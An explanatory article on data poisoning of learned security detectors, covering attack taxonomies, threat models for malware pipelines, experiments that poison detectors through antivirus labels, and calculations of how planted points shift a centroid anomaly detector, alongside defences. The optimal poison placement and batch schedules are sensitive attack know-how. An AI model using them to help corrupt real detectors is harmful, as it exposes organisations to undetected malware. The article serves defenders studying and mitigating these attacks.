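# Integrity attacks on learned security systems: subtle data poisoning and the defences against it

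## Learned detectors and what an integrity attack does to them

Spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors classify messages, files and traffic as harmless or malicious. Experts once wrote the rules for this by hand, but handwritten rules often fail on new attacks, so many of these systems now learn their rules from examples. These learned systems, called detectors here, need fresh examples. Many examples come from outside sources, such as incoming mail, uploaded files and network traffic, and some of those come from attackers.

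Data poisoning means influencing a detector through its training data. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack came in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to make malicious inputs pass as harmless. An attacker who does this by poisoning the training data has good reason to avoid damaging the detector's other performance, because operators who see the detector fail will look for the cause or switch it off. They will probably keep using a detector that misses the attacker's malware but still catches everyone else's.

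### How a detector learns

A detector works on a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from each file or message. In a spam filter, these can be as simple as a count of each word, but for Windows programs they are more elaborate. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 3.2 million files that represents each program with 2,568 numbers, including its size, how often each byte value occurs, details of its header and digital signature, and matches for 76 telling strings or string patterns. The choice of features limits what a detector can tell apart. For example, a filter that only counts words cannot distinguish two messages with the same words in a different order.

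Each example also needs a label, harmless or malicious. Nobody can check millions of files by hand, so the labels used to train a malware detector come mostly from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known ties to each other flagged it, and harmless if no product did in a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. They discarded the cases in between.

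Learning from labelled examples is known as supervised learning. As Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set it out, the training algorithm searches a family of functions for the function *f* that makes the total loss smallest:

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the list of features of example *i*, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the answer f(xᵢ) departs from the label. The sum runs over all training examples, including the attacker's. A few planted examples hardly matter where genuine ones are plentiful, but they may be enough to change f where genuine ones are scarce. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes this effect in SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. The scores of rare words rest on little evidence, so a handful of attack emails can shift them quickly.

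Most detectors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer harmless inputs (false positives) but miss more malicious ones (false negatives). Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, cite figures for the original 2018 EMBER malware detector, which caught just over 92.99% of malware with a false positive rate below 0.1%, and more than 98.2% with a rate just under 1%. Operators often accept the lower detection rate, because a scanner that blocks one harmless program in a hundred would be a nuisance on an office network. SpamBayes eases this trade-off by using two thresholds, which divide mail into spam, legitimate mail and a middle class marked "unsure".

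An anomaly detector trains only on normal activity and raises an alarm when new activity departs too far from it, so it can in principle catch a kind of attack that nobody has recorded. Its training data often isn't labelled, so whatever happens during training counts as normal, and an attacker doesn't have to get past the labelling step that helps protect a supervised detector. Huang and colleagues studied an anomaly detector built to spot unusual surges of traffic in an internet provider's backbone network. The method assumes that its training traffic contains nothing malicious. When the researchers added extra traffic to a chosen route during training, the detector learned to treat large swings on that route as normal and missed later denial-of-service attacks there.

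### Three ways to classify an attack

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues reserved "attack" for an action against the learning system and used "intrusion" for an action against the computers it protects. In these terms, poisoning for integrity is an attack that prepares for an intrusion.

They then classified attacks along three axes, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later refined. The first is influence. *Causative* attacks, now usually called poisoning, affect the training data, while *exploratory* attacks probe or evade the finished detector without affecting its training. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack produces false negatives that let intrusions in, and an availability attack produces so many errors that the detector becomes unusable. (The 2006 definition of availability counted errors of both kinds, whereas the 2010 version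 speaks mainly of false positives.) The third, specificity, is a spectrum from attackers with one particular message or program in mind to those for whom any success will do.

The spam examples below follow the scenarios in the 2010 paper.

| Influence | Harm | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Integrity | Harmless mail reuses the words of one planned spam, so that the retrained filter passes that spam | The same preparation for a spam with many variants, any one of which will do |
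| Poisoning | Availability | Attack mail contains words guessed from one expected legitimate email, so that the filter blocks it | Attack mail contains a whole dictionary, so that the filter blocks ordinary mail |
| Probing | Integrity | The sender disguises the wording of one chosen spam | The sender alters several campaigns in different ways and uses whatever gets through |
| Probing | Availability | Spam carries one victim's address as its sender, and bounces and angry replies bury that inbox | The same flood hits inboxes across an organisation |

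Barreno and colleagues built both of the poisoning attacks on availability and measured them against SpamBayes. The integrity scenarios in the table are hypothetical, and they face practical obstacles. The filter has to retrain on the planted messages before the real campaign starts, and a spam full of words that strongly indicate spam would be hard to prepare in this way. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks on the learning part of a system that fit the table's bottom row, and someone who only wants to cause disruption has easier methods.

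Later authors use the same words differently, which can mislead readers who compare results. NIST's "integrity violation" covers any attack that shifts a system's predictions towards the attacker's objective, whether it causes false positives or false negatives. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) likewise reports an "integrity" attack on Android malware detectors in which five poisoned app variants, 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make the detectors flag TikTok, a harmless app, as malware. Barreno and colleagues would call this a targeted availability attack because it produces a false positive. The narrower sense of "integrity attack", in which malicious inputs pass as harmless, is the useful one for defenders worried about intrusions.

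### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion is the probing kind of integrity attack. The attacker alters a malicious input until an already trained detector misses it, without changing the detector. Poisoning changes the detector itself, so the later intrusion may need no disguise. Huang and colleagues noted in 2011 that spammers' known attacks on working filters were mostly evasion, either by disguising suspicious words or by adding innocent ones.

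In a backdoor attack, the attacker first poisons the training data so that the detector learns to treat a chosen pattern, the trigger, as a sign of harmlessness, and later adds the trigger to the malware. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) describes an attack that makes the model err on naturally occurring inputs from one group, so a defender has no trigger to find.

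Košťál and Jureček's experiments include a clear example of each attack. For evasion, they used existing tools to modify Windows malware in ways meant to preserve its function. The EMBER detector, whose training data had not been tampered with, missed 18,441 of the 18,750 malicious files it had caught before they were modified.

To test poisoning, new detectors were trained with some of the modified malware added to the training set under the label "harmless". When these mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of held-back modified malware that the detector missed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Yet its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.9960 on the untouched test set both with and without the poison.

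The unchanged F1 score deserves more weight than the 92.8%. That detector was trained on a few malware families with many near-identical files, and the unpoisoned version's F1 score fell to 0.43 on a more varied collection. A detector trained on the varied collection without poison already missed 72.9% of modified malware, so an attacker had less to gain there. The experiment also depended on wrong labels. When Košťál and Jureček added the same kind of files with the correct label, the detectors generally got better at catching them.

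The terminology can mislead here too. Košťál and Jureček report an "evasion rate" for their poisoned detectors, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of poisoning through mistaken antivirus labels, uses "evasion" for malware that passes as harmless and "defamation" for harmless software that gets flagged. In both cases the attacker has changed the training data, so the attack is poisoning.

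### Three places where poison could show

Poisoning can show up in individual samples, in their labels, or in the error rates of the trained detector. An attack that escapes a check on one of these may be obvious from another, so calling it "subtle" or "undetected" means little unless we know which check it escaped.

Unlike an email that contains an entire dictionary, an innocent message that happens to share its vocabulary with a future spam email doesn't look odd to someone who opens it. Filters that clean training data generally rely on poisoned samples being different from ordinary ones. NIST notes that these filters work better against backdoors when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data than when the poison is sparse and stealthy.

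A competent reviewer would catch the mislabelled malware in Košťál and Jureček's experiment, even with a steady F1 score. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels and every poisoned sample is labelled correctly, so a reviewer would find no such error. NIST considers this a realistic case for malware, because attackers can submit files to threat intelligence platforms while antivirus products or other outside methods supply the labels. Barreno and colleagues describe an early example in their 2010 survey, the "red herring" attack on Polygraph, a system that learned signatures of computer worms. The attackers added irrelevant features to the worms used for training, all of which were correctly labelled as worms. Polygraph learned that a worm must have those features, so it missed later worms without them.

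An availability attack is usually easy to notice in the overall error rates, which operators are most likely to watch. Barreno and colleagues raised SpamBayes's false positive rate to 10% using an ordinary English dictionary, which was not the strongest version of the attack, and they judged the filter unusable at that rate. Checking the labels would not have exposed the attack, because the attack emails were correctly labelled as spam, but users would soon have noticed that mail was missing. NIST says that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning because the degradation is so large.

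An integrity attack can be far smaller. The *EMBER2024* test set has 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files. The paper's own detector catches 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, so it misses about 16,700 malicious files and raises about 3,000 false alarms. Suppose one malware family makes up 0.2% of the malicious files (606 files) and the detector catches them all. If poisoning makes the detector miss the whole family and changes nothing else, the attack success rate is 100%. But the detection rate falls only from 94.48% to 94.28%, the false positive rate stays the same, and accuracy over all 606,000 files falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

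An operator might be able to detect that drop statistically. If the files were independent of one another, the standard error of a detection rate measured on 303,000 malicious files would be about 0.04 points, so a drop of 0.2 points would stand out from chance. With 3,000 malicious files, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, too large to distinguish the drop from chance. The main difficulty is that operators retrain because malware changes, so each new version is used on a different mix of files. In the *EMBER2024* test set, 2,709 files, or 0.9% of the malware, came from 75 families that were absent from the training data, and Joyce and colleagues found that the detector did worse on files from such families. A few more or fewer of them in a given month could plausibly change the detection rate as much as the lost family would.

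A family with 606 test files is also large. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families among the malicious files, and 3,124 of those had five files or fewer in the training and test sets combined. If the detector stopped catching a family with ten test files, its detection rate would fall by about 0.003 points, which no operator would investigate. An attacker can also poison a continuously trained detector gradually, which Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 may be difficult to detect.

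Such an attack stays out of the overall figures more because it is narrow than because its errors are false negatives. An integrity attack that made a scanner miss half of all malware would be obvious on any reasonable test, while the attack on TikTok, which caused a false positive, left the detectors accurate on the other test samples. False positives are more likely to be noticed afterwards, because users are likely to complain about a blocked app or a missing email. Malware that passes as harmless raises no alarm, and its victim may learn of it only when the damage appears.

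## Mapping who can write to the training data and its labels

To judge whether poisoning threatens a particular detector, a defender can start by tracing its training data. Each item came from a source, a person or program labelled it, and some time passed before the detector trained on it. An attacker needs influence at one or more of these points, and many sources leave at least one open to strangers.

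### Tracing each item back to its source

The defender first lists the data sources and records, for each one, who can add items, who or what labels them, and how long an item takes to reach training. The table gives typical answers for five common sources, but these differ between organisations, especially on timing.

| Source | Who can add to it | Where the label comes from | What sets the delay before training |
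|---|---|---|---|
| User reports on email | Anyone with an account | The user who presses "spam" or "not spam" | How often the filter retrains |
| Shared malware repositories | Anyone who can upload a file | Verdicts of antivirus products | Any waiting period before the final scan, then the next retraining |
| Honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks) | Anyone who finds the decoy | Usually an assumption that whatever arrives is malicious | How often the operator exports the catch |
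| Network traffic | Anyone who can send traffic over the monitored link | Often nothing, so all of it counts as normal | How often the detector retrains |
| Sensors in a plant or building | Someone with access to the device, the process or the network between | Often nothing, as with traffic | How often the detector retrains |

Components from elsewhere belong on the list too, because whoever trained a pretrained model also chose the data it learned from.

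The map should also record what an attacker could do at each source. Most outsiders can only add data. A spammer, for example, can send more mail but cannot rewrite other people's. Editing usually requires access to the stored data or to a device that produces it, so compromising a sensor lets an attacker change data in a way that no number of fake email accounts would. Some cases fall in between. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) studies a system that predicts, partly from tweets, which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can't add a flaw to the official databases, but can post fake tweets that change the features of one already there.

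The map should record who controls the labels separately from who controls the data. A spammer who also holds accounts with the email provider can send a message to those accounts and then label it. In other systems, another program supplies the labels. Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes a spam model that trains on message headers from the company's user network and uses the verdicts of a separate anti-spam engine as labels. A sender can influence those labels only by writing mail that the engine misjudges, so the defender also has to work out who can influence that engine's verdicts.

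The share of a training set that an attacker could supply depends heavily on the set's size. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. For a filter trained on 10,000 emails, that is 100 emails, which anyone can send, but for a large provider it could be millions. Limits on each account help less than one might hope, because attackers can buy more accounts. In *Attacks against machine learning*, the Google researcher Bursztein (2018) describes forums where criminals routinely buy accounts and internet addresses, and he names the industry's own rate limits as a major reason for that trade.

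The attacker's overall share of the training data can also be misleading, because planted examples matter most where genuine ones are scarce. It's worth estimating that share within the groups of files or messages the attacker most wants to get through, as well as in the whole set.

Attackers are also limited by the need to keep a file or message working. Malware has to run on the victim's machine, and spam has to stay readable. But poisoned training samples often don't have to work, because a detector that reads files without running them can learn from a broken program as easily as from a working one. If the labelling step runs each file in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching suspicious programs, a broken sample is more likely to stand out.

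A long delay before training forces the attacker to plan further ahead and gives antivirus companies time to correct a wrong verdict. It also means the detector isn't trained on the most recent examples.

### Writing down what the attacker knows

Suciu and colleagues devised the FAIL model because papers on attacks described their attackers inconsistently. One "black-box" attacker knew every feature the detector used, while another had only the raw files. FAIL replaces such labels with four entries: features, algorithm, instances and leverage.

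An attacker who cannot see the real detector builds a stand-in and tests the poison on it, hoping that the poison will work the same way on the real one. The first three entries determine how closely the stand-in resembles the real detector, and the fourth limits what the attacker can make.

- *Features*: which features can the attacker read, and do they know the exact values? A commercial malware detector might combine well-known features, such as the system calls that a program makes, with a private reputation score.
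- *Algorithm*: does the attacker know the type of model, the training method and the finished model's parameters?
- *Instances*: does the attacker have all, some or none of the training data, and is it enough to train a good stand-in? An attacker with too little data may exploit a gap that the real training set fills, and so overestimate the attack.
- *Leverage*: which features can the attacker change, and what else changes along with them?

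The features an attacker can read may differ from those they can change. An attacker may alter a feature without knowing that the detector uses it, so secrecy alone does not prevent tampering. Features the attacker cannot change may counteract the effect of those they can, in which case the attack needs more poisoned samples.

FAIL has no letter for the number of samples or for control over labels, and both are important in poisoning. Suciu and colleagues treat the number of samples as a separate "budget" constraint. They assume that an "oracle", such as VirusTotal or a human reviewer, assigns the labels and that the attacker cannot choose them. This was a sensible correction to earlier targeted attacks, which required control of the labelling. Clean-label backdoors need no wrong labels. Some attackers cannot set a label but can mislead whoever sets it, and a threat model should have a separate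 line for this.

Suciu and colleagues also use the model to examine defences, asking whether each one works by hiding something from the attacker or by limiting what the attacker can do. A secret feature stops helping once somebody leaks or guesses it, but a cap on each uploader's files still works even if everyone knows about it.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy (March 2025) is broader and less detailed than FAIL. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats control over training data and control over labels as separate capabilities, which fills one of the gaps in FAIL. An entry for a threat to a malware detector might read: supervised learning, training stage, integrity violation, can add data but not set labels, partial knowledge of the system. The entry should also state which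 error the attacker wants, because NIST's "integrity violation" includes false positives. Such an entry has enough detail to find the relevant research but too little to judge the risk to a particular company, and FAIL's questions are better for that.

### A threat model for one malware detector

Suppose a security company retrains a Windows malware detector every month on 500,000 files from the last three months, most of them from a shared repository. The company labels the files by the *EMBER2024* rule, which requires at least five antivirus detections for a malware label and a 30-day wait for a harmless one. The attacker is a criminal group that wants one malware family to evade the detector.

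| Entry | This detector |
|---|---|
| Goal | The detector misses one family and still catches the rest |
| Way in | The group can upload files to the repository but cannot edit or delete other people's |
| Labels | No direct control, but the group can alter a file and scan it again to see which verdicts change |
| Features | The group knows the published features but not the company's private reputation score |
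| Algorithm | The group can guess the type of model but does not have its parameters |
| Instances | The group has public malware collections but not the files of the company's customers |
| Leverage | The group can change most of a file's contents but not its reputation. The final malware must run, while the poison need not |
| Delay | At least 30 days for a harmless label, then up to a month until the next retraining |

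The share that the group could supply takes a short calculation:

poison rate ≈ u × c × h / N

Here u is the number of altered files that the group uploads in time, c is the fraction of them that the company collects, h is the fraction of those collected that are labelled harmless, and N is the size of the training set. If the group uploads 9,000 files, the company collects one in ten, and a third of those are labelled harmless, then 300 poisoned files reach training, which is 0.06% of the training set.

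The company could lower the poison rate by collecting fewer files from unknown uploaders or by labelling more strictly. If all 300 files are variants of one program and the company keeps at most five near-identical files, the rate falls to 0.001%.

The value of h is the hardest to estimate, and the attack depends on it. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulated a similar pipeline, with an incoming feed, a labelling step that could also reject files, and an attacker who trained a stand-in model on public data. In the most damaging case, slightly altered malware labelled as harmless made up 2.85% of the training data, and the share of malware the detector caught fell from 94.72% to 86.03%. The paper reports that performance stayed stable when the altered malware was labelled correctly, but gives no figures.

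Much of that fall probably came from the detector's threshold rising from 0.60 to 0.79. Its false positive rate dropped from 3.2% to 0.92%, while its ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones hardly changed. Malware with a harmless label counts as a false positive when the detector flags it during training, so a procedure that aims for few false positives will tend to raise the threshold. The experiment was also small, with 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

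Dolejš and colleagues tried a stricter labelling rule, under which three models, each trained on a different group of features, had to agree before a file could enter training. The rule stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware, but it also held back 15.5% of the clean data. They cite an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day worldwide, and 15.5% of that would be nearly 87,000 files, far too many to review by hand.

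### How antivirus labels let an attacker in

Dolejš and colleagues imposed the wrong labels themselves. *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, from September 2026, tests whether an attacker could get them from antivirus products.

Antivirus products still rely heavily on signatures, which are specific byte patterns from known malware. Learned detectors mostly combine features from much larger parts of a file. An attacker can therefore make a very small change that removes the pattern an antivirus product matches but leaves the learned detector's features almost the same. The antivirus product then labels the altered malware harmless, and a detector that trains on enough such files will also misclassify the original malware. An attacker can also do the reverse, adding malware-like bytes to a harmless program so that it is labelled as malware.

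This attacker needs to see antivirus verdicts but does not need to know the detector's features, algorithm or training data, so keeping those details secret is no defence. By contrast, the attack that made Android detectors flag TikTok depended on a part of the app that those detectors ignored.

The experiment used 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and eight detectors with six kinds of features, ranging from hand-picked statistics to images made from a file's bytes. Thirteen antivirus products checked the poisoned files, and a file was labelled malicious if any one of them flagged it. The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, created between five and 100 poisoned files for each, retrained every detector from scratch and tested it on the 60 targets. The table gives the averages over the eight detectors.

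| Poisoned files per target | Poison rate, all targets together | Malicious targets missed | Harmless targets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.220% | 54.17% | 58.33% |
| 10 | 0.404% | 69.58% | 71.25% |
| 25 | 0.955% | 83.73% | 80.42% |
| 50 | 1.874% | 85.41% | 81.25% |
| 100 | 3.711% | 96.66% | 87.50% |

The paper's main result is an average attack success rate of 92.08% across both kinds of target, at 100 files each, with a "poisoning budget" of 0.06%. That budget is the share of the training data for each target. The poison rate in that experiment, counting everything the attacker supplied, was 3.711%. When the researchers attacked one program at a time, a rate of about 0.06% was enough to make all eight detectors misclassify the target, but they tried this with only two programs, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

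For a defender, the top row of the table is more worrying than the bottom one. Five files per target were enough for the detectors to miss more than half of the malicious targets, so a limit of five near-identical files, as in the example above, might not be strict enough. (That company's training set is about three times as large, which could help a little.)

A defender could hardly have detected the attack from overall accuracy, as one would expect of such a narrow attack. The eight detectors had an average F1 score of 97.43% without poison, and the largest average drop in any setting was 0.15 percentage points.

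Six published defences did not help much. Five of them removed the most suspicious 5% of the files in each class, and the sixth split the training data into five parts and combined the resulting models' outputs by vote. With labels from the 13 products, the attack's average success rate after a defence was still between 82.14% and 86.67%. A filter based on each sample's training loss had the best single result, cutting the attack's success against one image-based detector from 100% to 55%. None of the six checked where a file came from or was designed to limit near-copies, although the attack relies on many close variants of the same program.

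The integrity attack looks much weaker outside the laboratory. The researchers submitted 30 of their altered malicious files to VirusTotal, and the average number of products that flagged a file fell from 52.40 to 29.43. Under the rule in the example above, five detections are enough for a malicious label, so files like these would enter training correctly labelled and h would be close to zero. Newer malware that few products recognise might need much less alteration, but the researchers did not test that. They estimate that their method could be extended to about 70 products with only small changes to each file, but say that the estimate is rough and proves nothing about complete evasion.

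The opposite attack did work on VirusTotal. Thirty harmless files went from no detections to an average of 25.90, above the threshold of about ten that many dataset builders use to label a file as malware. A company that relies on these labels therefore has stronger evidence of false positives than of false negatives.

The success rates also apply only if the victim collects the attacker's submissions. VirusTotal lets ordinary users upload files and gives paying subscribers access to them, so an attacker's files could reach a victim this way, but the researchers added the poisoned files to the training sets themselves. A real company might sample only part of the feed, discard near-duplicates or rescan files later, and the paper leaves all of this to future work. It recommends recording where each file came from, limiting the number or weight of very similar files, and checking further when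 antivirus results conflict or a label suddenly changes. These precautions seem sensible, and the first two take little effort, but nobody has yet measured how well they work against this attack.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Bursztein, of Google, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

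This is good evidence that attackers try to corrupt labels as well as data, but much weaker evidence that the method works. Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts changed what the filter let through, how many reports they involved, or how Google established the spammers' purpose. Someone might also report spam as "not spam" just to improve a particular sender's reputation, without intending to influence the next retraining. Bursztein advises limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight, so that no small group can supply a large part of the training data.

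The other frequently cited case concerns VirusTotal. *ATLAS* (2020), the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples in a short time. The samples had the same compile time and shared between 74% and 98% of their code, and the researchers concluded that someone had made them from one original with a tool that automatically rewrites programs. Most of the variants would not run, yet several antivirus vendors classified them as the ransomware.

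The case shows that an unidentified outsider could put a batch of artificial files into a shared repository and that antivirus companies would label them. MITRE also states that the files poisoned the data that machine learning models use to identify the family, but its entry names no affected model, reports no change in any detector's errors and lists no references. The uploader's motive is unknown, and the uploader may only have been trying out the tool. The incident would also be an unusual integrity attack, because the files were labelled malicious, which would normally teach a detector to flag more files. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description, so it is not independent confirmation.

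An antivirus company that had stored the source and upload date of every training file could have answered the question for its own detector by removing the batch, retraining and comparing the results.

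## Calculating how far slow poisoning can move a detector

A defender can measure the damage after an attack by removing a suspect batch and retraining. For a simple enough detector, the defender can also calculate in advance how much damage a given amount of poison could do. The best-studied case is an anomaly detector that treats everything within a fixed distance of an average as normal. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces this work to the design of virus and intrusion detectors in 2005 and 2006, when researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could systematically mislead the learning methods they were proposing.

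### A detector that trains only on what it accepts

We can picture the features of a web request as a point in space. The detector calculates the mean *c* of its training points and accepts a new point *x* if the distance between them is at most *r*:

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The detector accepts any point within a distance *r* of its centre *c* and raises an alarm for anything further away. The operator fixes *r*, and the detector retrains by recalculating *c*. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular intrusion that lies outside the accepted region. They know how the detector works and where its centre is, and they can add points but cannot change or delete any.

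If the detector trained on everything it received, an attacker could move its mean any distance with a single planted point. With *n* points already in the training set, a new point at distance L from the mean moves the mean by L/(n+1), and the attacker can make L as large as they like. In the model that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006, the detector trains on a new point only if it has accepted that point as normal, so a point further than *r* from the mean cannot move it.

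This rule also determines the best place for the poison. We can write any acceptable point as c + b, where the length of b is at most r. Only the part of b that points towards the intrusion helps the attacker, and that part is largest when b points straight at the intrusion and has length r. The best poison therefore lies where the line from the centre to the intrusion crosses the edge of the accepted region. The detector accepts each of these points as normal, so none of them raises an alarm.

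A single batch of poison, however large, cannot move the centre by more than one radius, because every poison point lies within one radius of the old centre. But retraining moves the whole accepted region, so the attacker can place the next batch further out. The rule limits how far the detector moves in each round of retraining but not in total, so an attacker who is willing to wait can eventually get any intrusion accepted.

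### Trading points for time

Barreno and colleagues calculated how many points this takes. In their basic model, the detector has a starting centre, but from the first retraining onwards all of its training points come from the attacker.

Let M_k be the number of points the attacker has planted by the end of round *k*. The new points all sit one radius ahead of the current centre, so the centre moves by the fraction of the training set that they make up. Measured in radii, that is

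shift in round k = 1 − M_(k−1)/M_k

In the first round there are no earlier points, so even one planted point moves the centre by a full radius. Over T rounds the total shift is

D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_(T−1)/M_T)

The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be small. If the first round uses one point and the total is M, the fractions multiply to 1/M. Numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the attacker should multiply the total by the same factor in every round. Solving for M gives the least effort that can produce a shift of D radii:

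M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

For example, an intrusion four radii from the centre needs a shift of D = 3. Moving the centre that far in four rounds takes 27 points, in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. The first batch moves the centre by one radius. Each later batch makes up two thirds of the training set at that stage, so it moves the centre by two thirds of a radius.

The attack needs fewer points when it is spread over more rounds. Over ten rounds the formula gives about 9.6 points, and with no limit on the number of rounds it approaches e^(D−1), or about 7.4. Since points can only be added whole, the smallest attack in practice uses 11 points over at least ten rounds. Rushing takes more points because old poison stays in the training set and holds the centre back. Ten points in the first round would achieve no more than one, and they would make every later step harder.

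The shift, measured in radii, must also be smaller than the number of rounds, so no amount of poison can move this detector by three radii in three rounds. The attack takes about four months if the detector retrains monthly, but the attacker could finish in an afternoon if it retrains every hour.

Barreno and colleagues recognised that the lack of clean data was a weakness of the model, because it lets an attacker shift the detector by up to one radius with very few poisoned points. If the training set starts with N clean points, they give a stronger bound of N(e^D − 1) poisoned points.

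### What happens when the detector forgets

The same bound follows from a short calculation in Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, which considers a detector that retrains after every accepted point. Suppose it starts with *n* clean points and keeps all its data. The first poisoned point moves the centre by 1/(n+1) of a radius, the second by 1/(n+2), and so on, so *i* poisoned points produce a shift of

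D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

To shift the detector by D radii, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. The whole training set must grow by a factor of about 2.7 for each further radius. *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (Nelson and Joseph, 2006) had already shown this exponential growth, and Kloft and Laskov call the result "surprisingly optimistic".

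When a detector keeps all its training data, each new point counts for less and less, whether it is poisoned or clean. This slows the attacker, but it also makes the detector respond ever more slowly when normal traffic changes. Most detectors of this type therefore use a training window instead, discarding a point whenever a new one arrives.

Kloft and Laskov start with the version that is easiest to analyse, in which the detector takes away one point's worth of weight at the current mean each time it adds a new point. The training set stays at *n* points, so every poisoned point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it:

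D = i/n

A detector that discards a random point moves at the same speed on average. For n = 1,000, when every new point comes from the attacker, the two formulas give these numbers of poisoned points:

| Shift needed, in radii | Keeping all data | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 53,598 | 4,000 |

If the detector keeps all its data, an attacker needs about three times as many poisoned points for a shift of two radii and about 13 times as many for a shift of four. It makes little difference in the top two rows, which show the smallest and largest shifts that Kloft and Laskov found they needed for real web exploits. The exponential bound would therefore have given that detector very little extra protection.

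Many real windows drop the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov say this case can be handled in a similar way. The shift does grow roughly linearly in the long run, but it grows faster than i/n because the first points to leave the window are clean ones, which lie around the original centre and had kept the mean near it. Calculating the same attack for n = 1,000 gives a shift of two radii after about 1,160 points, compared with 2,000 in the table.

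A fourth option is to discard whichever old point is most similar to the new one. Kloft and Laskov tried it on artificial data with a window of 100 points and between 2 and 100 features. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and it moved faster with more features, although similar poisoned points might be expected to mostly replace one another and leave the rest of the training set intact. With many features, this detector was even easier to move than the one that discards weight at the mean.

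### A limit that patience cannot beat

All these calculations assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Usually, clean data also keeps arriving and pulls the centre back towards where it started.

Let ν be the share of new points that come from the attacker. Suppose the centre has moved by D radii and has stopped there. The attacker's points sit one radius ahead of it, at D + 1, while the clean points still average zero. The mean of the mixture must equal D, so

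D = ν(D + 1), which gives D = ν/(1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov prove a limit on the expected shift for a detector with a fixed window. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. The limit rises to 0.25 radii with 20% of the data and one radius with half. At 5%, the centre covers about 94% of the maximum distance by the time three windows' worth of data has arrived, and further poison mostly keeps it in place.

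This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential bound, under which a distant intrusion is difficult but still possible. An attacker with a steady 5% cannot expect to reach an intrusion more than 0.053 radii outside the boundary, however long the attack continues.

However, the guarantee limits only the centre's average displacement, and the actual displacement fluctuates around that average. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. For a window of 1,000 points and a 5% share, the standard deviation could be as high as about 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit on the average. The actual fluctuations may be much smaller, but an attacker who can follow the detector's state, as the model assumes, could wait for a favourable fluctuation before sending the intrusion. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula with a simulation, and the results followed it closely, but the window was 100,000 points,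 for which the bound on the standard deviation is only about 0.0024 radii.

### Restoring a safe state when false positives rise

The limit ν/(1 − ν) also assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. A detector that trains only on accepted data starts to reject some of them once its centre has moved, because clean points on the side away from the attack fall outside the boundary. Those points would have pulled the centre back the most. Without them, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises and the centre moves faster.

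But each rejected clean point is a false positive, so the attack now leaves a trace that the operator can measure. Kloft and Laskov use this for a defence. The operator sets a cap α on the false positive rate, and if the detector exceeds it, the system discards the current centre and loads an earlier one known to be safe. In their model this is the original centre, which came from clean data. With this rule in place, the expected shift stays below

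(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 1%, the limit is 0.063 radii. The expression equals (ν/(1 − ν) + α)/(1 − α), so a small cap adds roughly α to the earlier limit. This matters most when the attacker's share is small. With a share of 0.1% and a cap of 1%, the limit is about 0.011 radii, and nearly all of it comes from the false positives the operator is willing to tolerate.

To apply the rule, the operator has to know the false positive rate on clean traffic, but can't tell from an alarm alone whether the rejected request was harmless. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured the rate on 500 clean requests kept out of training. For practical use, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably, and only then training on it. Someone still has to check which of the rejected requests were harmless.

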